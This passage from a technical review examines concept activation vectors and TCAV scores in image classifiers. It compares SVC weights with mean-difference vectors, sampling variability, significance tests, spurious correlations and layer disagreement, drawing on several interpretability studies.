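The difference for timestamps in VGG16 is by far the largest. In ResNet50, the pattern-based CAV was only three or four percentage points better, and for brightness in EfficientNet-B0 there was no difference. In the Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the SVC's vector made the timestamp problem worse. But the weights of a logistic regression did about as well there as the pattern-based CAV, with 0.72 for timestamps and 0.62 for brightness, so not all classifiers failed.

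The choice of vector made almost no difference for band-aids, which occur naturally in the photographs of skin lesions. The uncorrected networks lost little accuracy when band-aids were present, so there was little to correct.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) report an exception in an earlier version of the paper. With brightened X-rays and ResNet18, the SVC's vector raised accuracy from 0.48 to 0.73, while the pattern-based CAV raised it only to 0.67. For timestamps in the same network, the pattern-based CAV reached 0.73, much better than the 0.59 with the SVC's vector, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 0.84 to 0.76.

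These experiments are good evidence that the mean difference is the safer choice for removing a shortcut, but weaker evidence that it represents the concept more accurately. *Probing the Probes* suggests that mean-based vectors may suit this task because they capture everything that accompanies the concept. A vector that covers more than the timestamp could remove the shortcut more thoroughly, and the loss of clean accuracy in ResNet18 may be a sign of this.

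### How similar are the two vectors?

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the same two kinds of vector and concluded instead that both methods find similar directions. Using 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, they found average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90 in seven networks. At the layer before the final prediction, the range across eight networks was wider, from 0.68 to 0.89.

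A cosine similarity of 0.85 is very high in a space with 100,000 dimensions, where two random vectors are almost perpendicular, but it still corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. The SVC's vector consists of 0.85 times the mean-difference direction plus 0.53 times a perpendicular direction. If the class score responds to the perpendicular direction in the opposite way, and at least 1.6 times as strongly as to the mean-difference direction, the sensitivity has the wrong sign. For gradients pointing in random directions, the two vectors would give opposite signs for about 18% of pictures. In the worked example, where the sign did flip, the cosine similarity is 0.78, almost exactly the average that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured at the last block of ResNet50. Their figures are therefore compatible with the errors that Pahde and colleagues describe.

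The angle depends on how much the SVC's multipliers α differ between pictures. If they are equal within each set, the SVC's vector points in the mean-difference direction. This happens when *C* is very low and the sets are the same size.

The multipliers also tend to be similar when there are few pictures and many activations. The pictures' differences from their set's average are then often nearly perpendicular to one another, so one picture can do little to cancel the variation in another. If these differences are also similar in size, the multipliers come out nearly equal. When a strong distractor such as brightness moves many pictures along the same line, however, the SVC can use unequal multipliers to cancel it. *Probing the Probes* reports a result that fits this account, though for logistic regression, in which classifier weights and mean differences were almost identical with 10 training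 examples but clearly different with 50.

Schmalwasser and colleagues justify the replacement differently, using Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariances within the sets. If the activations vary equally in all directions and without correlation, this multiplication changes only the vector's length. Shashua had shown that a linear SVC is equivalent to Fisher's discriminant computed from the support vectors alone, and in large layers most pictures are support vectors. But replacing Fisher's discriminant with the mean difference still requires equal variation in all directions, an assumption that Schmalwasser and colleagues themselves call strong and that a distractor violates.

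Some of the angle may also come from the random variation added by stochastic gradient descent, which Schmalwasser and colleagues used to fit their SVCs. The cosine similarity does not separate this variation from the effect of distractors.

In practice, both vectors often lead to the same conclusion. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that, for ladybirds in GoogLeNet, "polka-dotted" had the highest TCAV score in the earlier layers with either vector. They also used both vectors with ACE, which cuts pictures into patches and groups similar patches into concepts. For the class "lionfish" in Inception v3, patches with stripes ranked highest, scoring 0.78 with the mean-based vector and 0.73 with the SVC's.

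*Probing the Probes* computed TCAV scores for the concept "dog" for all 1,000 classes of ResNet50. The dog breeds scored about 0.7 with every type of vector, and the methods differed mostly by a small constant shift. This shift disappeared when the vectors used activations pooled over all positions. None of these comparisons had a known correct answer, so both methods could be wrong in the same way. Still, the results suggest that the choice of vector matters less for strong, obvious concepts than for borderline ones.

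### When to use the SVC

Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend the classifier's weights for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture. One example is the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which converts a picture's activations into a score for each of many concepts and predicts the class from those scores. The scores need to separate pictures well, and the weights help by cancelling distractors. In the worked example, switching to the mean difference would lower accuracy from 80% to 69%.

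That gain requires enough data for the classifier to learn how the activations vary together, and concept sets often don't provide it. In a smaller experiment, Schmalwasser and colleagues tested Fisher's discriminant, which has to estimate these relationships explicitly. Its accuracy in ResNet50 was 72%, compared with 87% for the SVC and 89% for the mean-based vector. The SVC works better with scarce data, but with 60 pictures per set it had no consistent advantage over the mean-based vector. It was more accurate in ConvNeXt, by 93% to 90%, and slightly less accurate in most of the other networks.

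*Probing the Probes*, which also used logistic regression, found a small advantage for classifiers in ResNet50. With 50 pictures per set, the classifiers were 83% accurate on new pictures and the mean differences were 80% accurate. More training pictures improved the classifiers but not the mean differences, because a few unusual examples have little effect on an average. The paper therefore recommends mean-based vectors when examples are scarce and classifiers when they are plentiful.

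This advice does not carry over directly to sensitivity. More pictures help an SVC cancel distractors, so in the worked example its vector would settle at 39 degrees from the concept's direction. A large concept set is a reason to trust the SVC's result on whether the concept is readable, but it does not make the weights a better description of the concept's effect. The SVC may still have an advantage for sensitivity if the concept pictures share other content that the negatives lack, because the mean difference always includes that content.

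An analyst can use the SVC to measure held-out accuracy and the mean difference to measure sensitivity, since computing an average adds almost no work. Calculating the sensitivity along both vectors also takes little extra work, and if the signs are opposite, the result depends on how the vector was obtained. Converting the SVC's weights into a pattern, as Haufe and colleagues propose, would often add little. When nearly all the training pictures lie on the edge of the margin, their scores are almost exactly +1 or −1, the same as their labels. The activations then have almost the same covariance with the scores as with the labels, so the conversion returns nearly the mean-difference direction.

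## How much the results change between random samples

An analyst who repeats the procedure with 60 new random photographs gets a different vector for "striped", and possibly a different TCAV score. This random variation averages out over many repetitions, but only if they vary everything that chance affects. Repeating the fit doesn't remove errors caused by distractors.

The results depend on which photographs are randomly sampled as negatives. They also depend on the concept pictures, since another search for striped things would have found pictures with other accidental features. The solver adds randomness too if it is stochastic gradient descent. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which gives recommendations for using concept vectors, the usual practice is to change only the negatives between fits and keep the same concept pictures. The spread of the results then doesn't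 reflect how much they depend on the choice of concept pictures.

### How far apart the vectors are

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this spread by fitting 30 vectors per concept, each with the same 60 concept pictures but 60 new random ones. They averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. Across layers, the averages were 0.22 to 0.45 for linear SVCs fitted by SGD and 0.60 to 0.83 for mean-based vectors. The table gives results for five of the networks, with separate figures for the last layer examined.

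| Network | SVC, all layers | Mean-based, all layers | SVC, last layer | Mean-based, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Inception v3 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

A similarity of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, yet the SVCs at this layer of ResNet50 were 98% accurate on new pictures. With 100,352 activations, many almost perpendicular vectors can separate the same pictures, so high accuracy doesn't show that the direction is stable. If gradients pointed in random directions, two SVC vectors at this angle would give opposite signs for 44% of pictures, compared with 19% for two mean-based vectors.

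Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that new negative examples change only one average in a mean-based vector, whereas the SVC relearns all its weights with a random solver, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The solver probably accounts for much of the difference. In their smaller rerun on ResNet50, the similarity was 0.40 for the SVC, 0.65 for logistic regression and 0.60 for ridge classification, which fits the labels by penalised least squares. They did not test an exact SVC solver, which would have isolated the effect of SGD. On chest X-rays, the SVC (0.46) was almost as stable as sparse logistic regression (0.50), while the mean-based vectors reached 0.79.

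The figures for mean-based vectors are inflated because all 30 vectors share the same concept average. If the concept pictures vary as much as the random ones, resampling the concept pictures too would lower a similarity of *c* to 2*c* − 1. The 0.82 for ResNet50 would become 0.64, and the lowest average, 0.60, would become 0.20. Concept pictures probably vary less than random ones, so the actual drop should be smaller.

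The 0.19 is hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.78 that Schmalwasser and colleagues found between SVC vectors and mean-based vectors at the same layer. If 30 vectors all had a similarity of 0.78 with one fixed direction, their average similarity to one another would be about 0.6 or more. The mean-based vectors vary slightly, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The comparison may also have used vectors averaged over several fits, in which case a single SVC vector is farther from the mean-based vector than 0.78 suggests.

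Averaging the vectors makes the results vary less between samples. If *s* vectors have an average pairwise similarity of *p*, their average has a similarity of *sp*/(1 + (*s* − 1)*p*) with the average of *s* others. For *p* = 0.19 and *s* = 30, this is 0.88.

### More negatives and the 1/*N* rule

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly a vector settles as the number of random pictures, *N*, grows while the concept set stays the same. They measure variability by adding up the variances of all the weights. Their main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and it rests on four assumptions:

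- The random pictures surround the average concept activation, so that in every direction some minimum share of them lies beyond it.
- The constant *b* falls just fast enough to offset the growing majority of negatives, which means that *N* times e to the power *b* approaches a fixed number.
- The weight vector approaches a fixed limit.
- Very large activations are rare enough, as they always are if the activations have an upper bound.

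The theorem's conclusion is that √*N* times the difference between the fitted vector and its limit approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Under one more technical condition, the variance is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*N*, so using ten times as many negatives cuts the variance to about a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third. The third assumption is already that the vector converges, and the theorem adds the rate of convergence. The limit depends on the concept pictures only through their number and their average activation, so adding negatives doesn't remove any accidental features of that average.

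For the mean difference, the rule holds exactly at every *N*. The concept average is fixed, so the variance equals the total variance of the random activations divided by *N*.

Wenkmann and Garreau give two versions for the hinge loss. One averages the loss over all pictures, as SGD software usually does. The number of concept pictures is fixed, so their share of the average shrinks as *N* grows, and only the negatives remain in the limiting objective. Setting *w* = 0 and *b* = −1 then makes both the loss and the penalty zero, so the weight vector shrinks towards zero. In that case, a falling variance is not evidence that the vector's direction is stable.

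The other version, which also covers kernel SVCs, gives the two sets equal weight regardless of size and leaves out the constant *b*. If no activation vector is longer than *K* and the penalty is λ, the variance of a linear SVC is at most 2*K*²/(λ²*N*). The proof shows that replacing one negative moves the weight vector by at most 2*K*/(λ*N*), and adds up the effects of *N* independent negatives. The bound confirms the 1/*N* rate but gives no useful estimate of the variance. For λ = 0.01 and *K* = 10, the penalty alone guarantees a lower variance than the bound does until *N* exceeds 5,000.

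To test the rule, Wenkmann and Garreau varied *N* from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each value, repeating the experiment ten times. They used four kinds of data:

- photographs, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted"
- census records, with "male" and "female" as concepts in a network that predicts high incomes
- film reviews, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives
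- pictures paired with text, in the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA

They conclude that variability falls approximately as 1/*N* for all methods and kinds of data. Their fitted curves for ResNet50 support this much better for the mean difference than for the SVC. The table shows the curves for the second block and their values at both ends of the range.

| Method | Fitted variability | At *N* = 10 | At *N* = 300 |
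|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 7.24/*N* + 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear SVC by SGD | 3.01/*N* + 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Using thirty times as many negatives reduces the SVC's variability by only about a third. The SVC curves also level off well above zero for the census records and for BERT, a language model used on the film reviews. SGD is a plausible cause, because the random order in which it processes the pictures still matters when there are more of them. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the random seed had almost no effect, but they tested this with logistic regression on the census records, so the result may not apply to SVCs.

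These figures agree with those of Schmalwasser and colleagues. For vectors of length one, the variability equals one minus the average pairwise cosine similarity. Wenkmann and Garreau seem to have scaled their vectors this way, judging by the size of their figures. If so, the SVC curve at *N* = 60 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.46, close to the 0.40 in the other study.

Using more concept pictures or a stronger penalty also made the vectors more stable. For applications that need the vector itself, such as removing a shortcut from a network, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the mean difference with as many negative examples as is practical.

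### Why the TCAV score may not settle

The concept sensitivity is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate as theirs. The TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivity, and that sign can remain unstable even as the sensitivity estimate becomes more precise. Suppose the estimated sensitivity for one picture is normally distributed around its true value *m* with a standard deviation of 1/√*N*.

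| *N* | Standard deviation | Chance of a positive sign, *m* = 0 | Chance of a positive sign, *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

If the concept has no effect on the picture's score, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative at every *N*. All pictures in a class share the same vector, so their signs can flip together. Near the output, where all pictures may have the same gradient, a neutral concept can get a TCAV score of 1 in one run and 0 in the next.

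In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to "borderline points", pictures whose sensitivity is at or near zero. But few pictures should have a true sensitivity of exactly zero, and as *N* grows, fewer of the others have sensitivities close enough to zero to change sign. The score should therefore still settle, although slowly.

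The paper's own fitted curves suggest that much of the plateau comes from unstable SVC vectors. At one layer of BERT, the curve for the SVC levels off at a standard deviation of 0.19, enough to change a score of 0.7 to 0.5, while the curve for the mean difference falls almost to zero. At the third block of ResNet50, the curves level off at 0.07 for the SVC and 0.01 for the mean difference.

### Averaging many scores or smoothing one

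For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of negatives each. They divided 2,000 random pictures into *s* groups, fitted one vector per group and averaged the scores. The variance of the average fell roughly as 1/*s*.

*α-TCAV* argues against dividing the pictures among several vectors, because each vector then uses less data and its signs are closer to random. In the example with *m* = 0.1, one vector from 400 pictures gives a positive sign with probability 0.98. With sixteen vectors from 25 pictures each, the share of positive signs averages 0.69, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. This share varies less from run to run than a single vector's sign would for a neutral concept, but it understates how consistently the true sensitivity is positive.

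The proposed alternative uses all the pictures for one vector and replaces the sign with a smooth function. For each picture *x* in the class, with sensitivity *S*(*x*), it computes

Φ(κ*S*(*x*)/τ(*x*))

and then averages the results. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, so it rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at *z* = 0. The number τ(*x*) is the standard deviation that the picture's sensitivity would have over new samples. For a mean-difference vector, the analyst can estimate it from the variation within the two sets, without refitting. The number κ sets how sharply the function rises, and a very large κ gives back the ordinary TCAV score.

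The paper recommends two values of κ. With κ = 1, the result for a picture is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for any value. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the expected score is the same as for the average over *s* groups, and the variance is never larger and is about a third smaller for a neutral concept. This guarantee assumes normally distributed vectors and a known τ(*x*).

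Suppose τ is 0.05 and two samples give sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01. The ordinary score counts them as 1 and 0. With κ = 1, they count as 0.58 and 0.42. With κ = 0.5, which matches five groups, they count as 0.54 and 0.46.

However, the result for a neutral concept does not converge under either setting. If *m* = 0, dividing the sensitivity by its own standard deviation gives a standard normal variable at every *N*. With κ = 1, the result for a picture is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 0.083, which improves on the 0.25 of a coin flip but does not shrink with more data. Multiplying the sensitivity by a constant instead of κ/τ would bring the result closer to 0.5 as *N* grows, but the analyst would then have to decide how large a sensitivity matters, and the scale differs between layers.

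The experiments use CUB, a collection of labelled bird photographs, with ten attributes and ten classes. The researchers trained a classifier three times on top of a fixed ResNet-18 and drew 250 new samples of 40, 160 and 400 pictures for each setting. All the vectors were mean differences, so the experiments did not test the method with SVCs. As predicted, κ = 0.5 closely reproduced the average over five groups, with less variance. The ordinary score varied most, but its variance also fell as the samples grew, as one would expect if exactly neutral pictures are rare. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts.

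To judge accuracy, the researchers compared the results with the signs given by a vector from a large reference set. They built one reference by pooling all birds with and without an attribute, and a second, balanced reference by comparing birds within each species and averaging over species. κ = 1 did best against the pooled reference, while κ = 0.5 was generally more robust against the balanced one. For some smoothed scores, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly with more data, because the vectors were converging to a direction that partly reflected which species had the attribute.

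### What the significance test establishes

In the t-test of Kim and colleagues, every refit uses the same concept pictures with different negatives. Passing the test therefore means only that, for those pictures, the average score over new negatives differs from 0.5. This rules out a result that depends on one unlucky set of negatives, but it doesn't show that other pictures of the same concept, such as stripes, would give a similar score.

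The test can pass far more meaningless concepts than it should. Suppose, as a simple model, that a meaningless concept set shifts all its scores by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that each new set of negatives adds independent variation of the same size. At the corrected threshold of 0.025, a valid test would pass 2.5% of meaningless concepts. This test would pass about 44% with ten refits and 92% with 500.

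Using more negatives per fit does not solve this either. *α-TCAV* shows that for mean differences, the variance due to the concept pictures remains even with unlimited negatives. If a fit uses 60 concept pictures and 60 negatives, and both sets vary equally, unlimited negatives would only halve the total variance.

*Explaining Explainability* compares the scores of 30 vectors per concept with those of vectors fitted to pairs of random sets. It uses Welch's t-test with a significance threshold of 0.01. This test allows the two groups to have different variances. All 30 vectors for a concept come from the same concept set, so the problem remains.

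The permutation test of Pfau and colleagues handles this better because each shuffle of the labels creates a new artificial concept set, so the scores for meaningless vectors include the variation that the t-test leaves out. They found that these vectors were not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimated their variance. However, testing many layers requires many shuffles. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, while a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests requires 0.001.

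A permutation test shows whether the chosen pictures give a more extreme score than arbitrary groupings do, but not how much the score depends on which concept pictures were chosen. To measure this, an analyst with 120 striped pictures could form four separate concept sets of 30 and give each its own negatives. If the four scores ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, 500 refits with any one of the sets would give a precise average but make the score seem more certain than it is.

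## Accurate classifiers that detect something else

Cars usually appear with roads. Suppose 80% of the photographs in a concept set for "car" show a road, and only 15% of the negatives do. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, a classifier that detects only roads labels 82.5% of held-out photographs correctly. Held-out accuracy does not reveal the mistake, because the held-out photographs contain the same association as the training photographs.

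Unlike a distractor such as brightness, roads do not cancel out of the mean difference. If a car shifts the activations by *u* and a road shifts them by *r*, the mean difference is

car − random = *u* + (0.80 − 0.15) × *r* = *u* + 0.65*r*

and more pictures from the same source will not change it. A class score that rises with roads and ignores cars can then have a positive sensitivity to "car".

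A linear SVC could in principle learn from the exceptions, such as a car on grass or an empty road. But it favours features that shift the activations a lot, because these need smaller weights and the penalty grows with the square of the weight. Moving the score from −1 to +1 between two groups a distance *d* apart takes a weight of 2/*d*. If roads shift the activations by 10 and cars by 1, the squared weights are 0.04 and 4, so the penalty for using roads is a hundredth of the penalty for using cars. The SVC can then fit the few exceptions with accidental features, which are plentiful when there are far more activations than pictures.

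Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the widest-margin classifier generally favours directions in which the activations vary most. They propose whitening the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation, which leaves the activations correlated, did about 10 points worse than no rescaling.

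Whitening helps only if the misleading feature varies more than the real one. It made no significant difference in a language task where the misleading feature was the presence of negation words. It also requires estimating how all the activations vary together, which can't be done reliably with a few dozen pictures.

### Training on false positives

*Probing the Probes* tested how accurate a classifier can be when it is trained without any examples of its concept. The researchers took 148 kinds of object from Broden, including cars, horses and buildings. For each kind, they trained a classifier on activations from a late layer of ResNet50, using 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then ran the classifier on more photographs without the object until it had wrongly labelled 50 as positive. Finally, they trained a second classifier, using these 50 false positives as the positive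 examples and the original negatives as the negative examples.

They tested both classifiers on 100 new photographs with the object and 100 without. The ordinary classifiers were 81% accurate on average. The second classifiers reached 74%, although their training data contained no photographs labelled with the object. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet". The researchers conclude that much of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy comes from spurious correlations between an object and features that are not necessary for it.

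The experiment used logistic regression without a penalty on the weights, not an SVC. When a flat boundary separates the training pictures perfectly, as it did for all 148 concepts, this regression has no finite best solution and the weights keep growing. Under gradient descent, their direction approaches that of the widest-margin boundary, which is also the direction of a linear SVC with a high *C*. Other optimisers can approach a different direction, and software stops after a finite number of steps, so the match may not be exact. The result probably applies to linear SVCs too, but the experiment did not test them.

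The similarity of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both classifiers used the same 50 negatives, which makes their vectors more similar. Two mean-difference vectors with the same negatives typically have a similarity of 0.5 even if their concept sets are unrelated random pictures, and classifier weights often behave like mean differences when there are few pictures. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet" are a fair comparison only if their classifiers also shared negatives, which the paper does not report.

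The first classifier also selected the pictures for the second. False positives are by definition on the positive side of the first boundary, so on average they lie farther along the first vector than typical negatives do. This would happen even if the first classifier had been trained on random labels. An analyst could measure both effects by repeating the procedure with random labels and giving the second classifier new negatives.

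The 74% accuracy is also hard to interpret because the training images were the first vector's false positives. Even if that vector represented cars perfectly, its false positives might be vans and buses, and a classifier trained on them could still detect many cars. The actual false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings, which only accompany cars, but many of those for "dog" showed other animals, which share features with dogs. The experiment therefore does not measure how much of the accuracy comes from the surroundings. It does show that a classifier can be almost as accurate as usual without training on any labelled example of its concept, so high accuracy alone cannot confirm what a vector represents.

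### Pooling and segmentation masks

The researchers then compared several ways to obtain a vector that corresponds more closely to the object. One is to pool the activations over all positions. They recommend this because image networks mostly compute the same features everywhere, and because a classifier with fewer weights can exploit fewer accidental features. The ordinary classifier for "building" relied heavily on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky, and pooling reduced this reliance.

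Segmentation masks, which outline the object in each training picture, guide training more directly. The researchers trained the weights so that the weighted sum of the activations at each position predicted whether that position lay inside the outline, much as Mikriukov and colleagues did for single photographs. For "car", the resulting vectors responded to shiny metal, while the ordinary classifiers responded to wheels and road. The researchers also averaged the two kinds of vector to get a mixed vector.

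The comparison of the methods used two measures. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test pictures after the background of each is replaced with a random picture that does not contain the object. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the classifier's score that come from inside the object's outline.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
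| Classifier | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Mean difference | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Segmentation | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Mixed, pooled | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Pooling improved accuracy for every method, and segmentation scores stayed about the same or improved. Of the two most accurate methods, the mixed vector had the better segmentation score and hard accuracy. But none of the vectors did well on the new backgrounds, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

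Hard accuracy may make the vectors look worse than they are, because it depends on the constant *b* as well as the direction. If removing roads lowers every car's score below zero, the classifier labels all the pictures negative and is right half the time, even if cars still score higher than everything else. Concept sensitivity uses only the direction, so a measure of how well the scores rank cars above the other pictures would be more relevant.

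A vector can also easily score well on the paper's robustness measure, which tests whether a change that leaves the object in place, such as flipping the picture, moves the activations along the vector. Robustness is one minus the average absolute cosine similarity between the vector and the movement. The ordinary classifiers scored 0.99 for flipping, but a random vector in a layer with 100,352 activations would score about 0.997, because it is nearly perpendicular to any movement. High robustness is therefore useful only if the vector also detects the concept.

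Testing the "dog" vectors on all 1,000 classes is another way to check what they represent. Dog breeds had TCAV scores of about 0.7 and most other classes scored close to 0.5, although scores also rose for some related animals, such as primates. Pooling reduced these extra peaks. The test needs no further labels and can reveal problems that accuracy misses. At several late layers, for example, dog breeds did not stand out, which the researchers attribute to the vector's direction and not to poor separation of the pictures. High scores for dog breeds are less conclusive, because a vector for collars and lawns might also raise the outputs for those classes.

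### When layers disagree

Analysts often test one layer and describe the result as a property of the network. *Explaining Explainability* examines whether this is justified. If *f* computes the activations of a later layer from those of an earlier one, the paper calls two vectors consistent when, for every input,

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*₁) + *v*₂

A step along the earlier vector must therefore always have the same effect as a step along the later one. Networks rarely meet this condition. Suppose *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising an activation from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1, but raising it from −3 to −2 changes nothing, so no single later step matches both cases. The paper proves that consistent vectors exist only if *f* is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with every step along *v*₁. In ResNet-50, the researchers could not find a consistent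 later vector for "striped" even when they searched for one directly.

This definition is very strict, and two inconsistent vectors can still give similar TCAV scores. The researchers therefore also measured how often the layers agreed on whether a score was above or below that of random vectors. If the score is above in a share *p* of the layers, the agreement is |2*p* − 1|, which is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. Agreement averaged 0.87 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet-50. But in 14% of cases it was 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result to the rest.

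Classifier accuracy did not show which layer to trust. The classifiers detected "striped" with more than 96% accuracy at every layer tested, but only the results from a late layer indicated that it raised the scores for tigers and leopards. The researchers suggest that vectors at different layers represent different parts of a concept. If so, the disagreement between layers is informative, and reporting only the layer with the clearest result would hide it.

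### Concepts that share a vector

The same paper calls a vector entangled with a second concept if the activations of pictures showing that concept also lie farther along the vector than those of pictures without it. To study this, the researchers built Elements, a set of generated images that each contain several small objects. They controlled the objects' shapes, colours, textures and positions, so they knew which combinations defined each class.

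One experiment used networks trained on three versions of a dataset of coloured shapes. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the classifier vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When only triangles could be red, the vectors became slightly similar. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits for the same concept. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

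In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, and the researchers conclude that it probably ignored colour and that the score was misleading. However, a network that used red as extra evidence for a triangle could be just as accurate, because every red object was a triangle. Recolouring a striped square red and measuring the change in the class score would show whether the network used colour this way.

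*Explaining Explainability* recommends comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting their scores. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", which often occur together in photographs of celebrities, have very similar vectors. It proposes a more drastic solution, a penalty that pushes concept vectors towards right angles, but warns that too strong a penalty probably yields perpendicular directions that no longer represent the concepts. Some overlap may also be worth keeping, because smiling raises the cheeks, and a vector that describes what smiling does to the activations should include some of this effect.

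### Position in the picture

A vector can also depend on where the concept appears. If the striped examples have stripes only on the left, the classifier may learn "stripes on the left". *Explaining Explainability* checks this by arranging the vector's weights in the layer's spatial grid and calculating the length of the weight vector at each position. When the examples had stripes on only one side, the weights on the other side were close to zero, so stripes there would hardly affect the sensitivity.

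The researchers also used this dependence to study a network they had trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left". They fitted separate vectors for stripes on each side. Scores were high for stripes on the left, but those for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random. A pooled vector could not have shown this difference, so pooling is unsuitable for questions about position, though it is a good default for concepts that can appear anywhere.

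### A melanoma classifier

To show how these problems combine, the researchers trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. They tested medical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and possible shortcuts, such as a ruler or dark corners in the picture, using 70 examples per concept.

The classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when random photographs served as negatives. Using photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60 to 75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts then often became more similar to each other than to the other vectors. The vector for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with the one for "irregular vascular structures" (0.11). The researchers attribute this to the shared negatives and conclude that the medical vectors do not support meaningful scores.

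Lesions with regular vessels and lesions with irregular vessels both have visible vessels, while the negatives have none, so both vectors should partly capture the presence of vessels and may not measure regularity. To test regularity, an analyst could use a relative CAV, with irregular vessels as the negatives, though low accuracy would still be a problem.

None of this was visible in the TCAV scores. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as doctors would expect, and many scores were consistent across layers and across both kinds of negatives. An analyst who checked only whether the results were plausible would have accepted them.

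The shortcuts were much easier to detect, with accuracies of 80 to 90%, but their scores were also hard to interpret. The vector for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the training pictures improved its accuracy but hardly changed this pattern. The ruler appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at another, although the classifiers' accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point.

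### Another source of pictures

All the checks so far use a single collection of concept pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the collection changes. They fitted vectors for 32 concepts in a ResNet18 scene classifier, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both parts of Broden. They used penalised logistic regression on the activations just before the final prediction.

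Both sets of classifiers ranked pictures well. The average probability that a picture with the concept scored higher than one without it was 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. For "rock" it was slightly negative, and even for "ceiling" it was only 0.27.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. A vector for "bed" may therefore pick up different surroundings depending on the collection.

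It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the surroundings, because two halves of ADE20k would also have given somewhat different vectors, and the paper does not report how similar those would have been. Classifier weights also depend on how the other features vary in each collection, because they cancel distractors, so mean differences might have agreed better. Still, with a similarity near zero, the sensitivities from one source barely predict those from the other.

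Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer of the scene network to reproduce its original predictions on each collection of pictures. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the original training data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale that adjusts for how common each label is, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3, compared with 39.9 for the concept "toilet" and 18.8 for "shower". The comparison favours the classes somewhat, because the network had been trained to recognise them. If bathrooms are easier to detect than toilets, a classifier for "toilet" may largely detect bathrooms. They therefore advise using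 only concepts that are easier to detect than the class. The vectors in *Probing the Probes* are consistent with this concern, as the one for "toilet" was most similar to those for "countertop" and "towel".

### Control tasks

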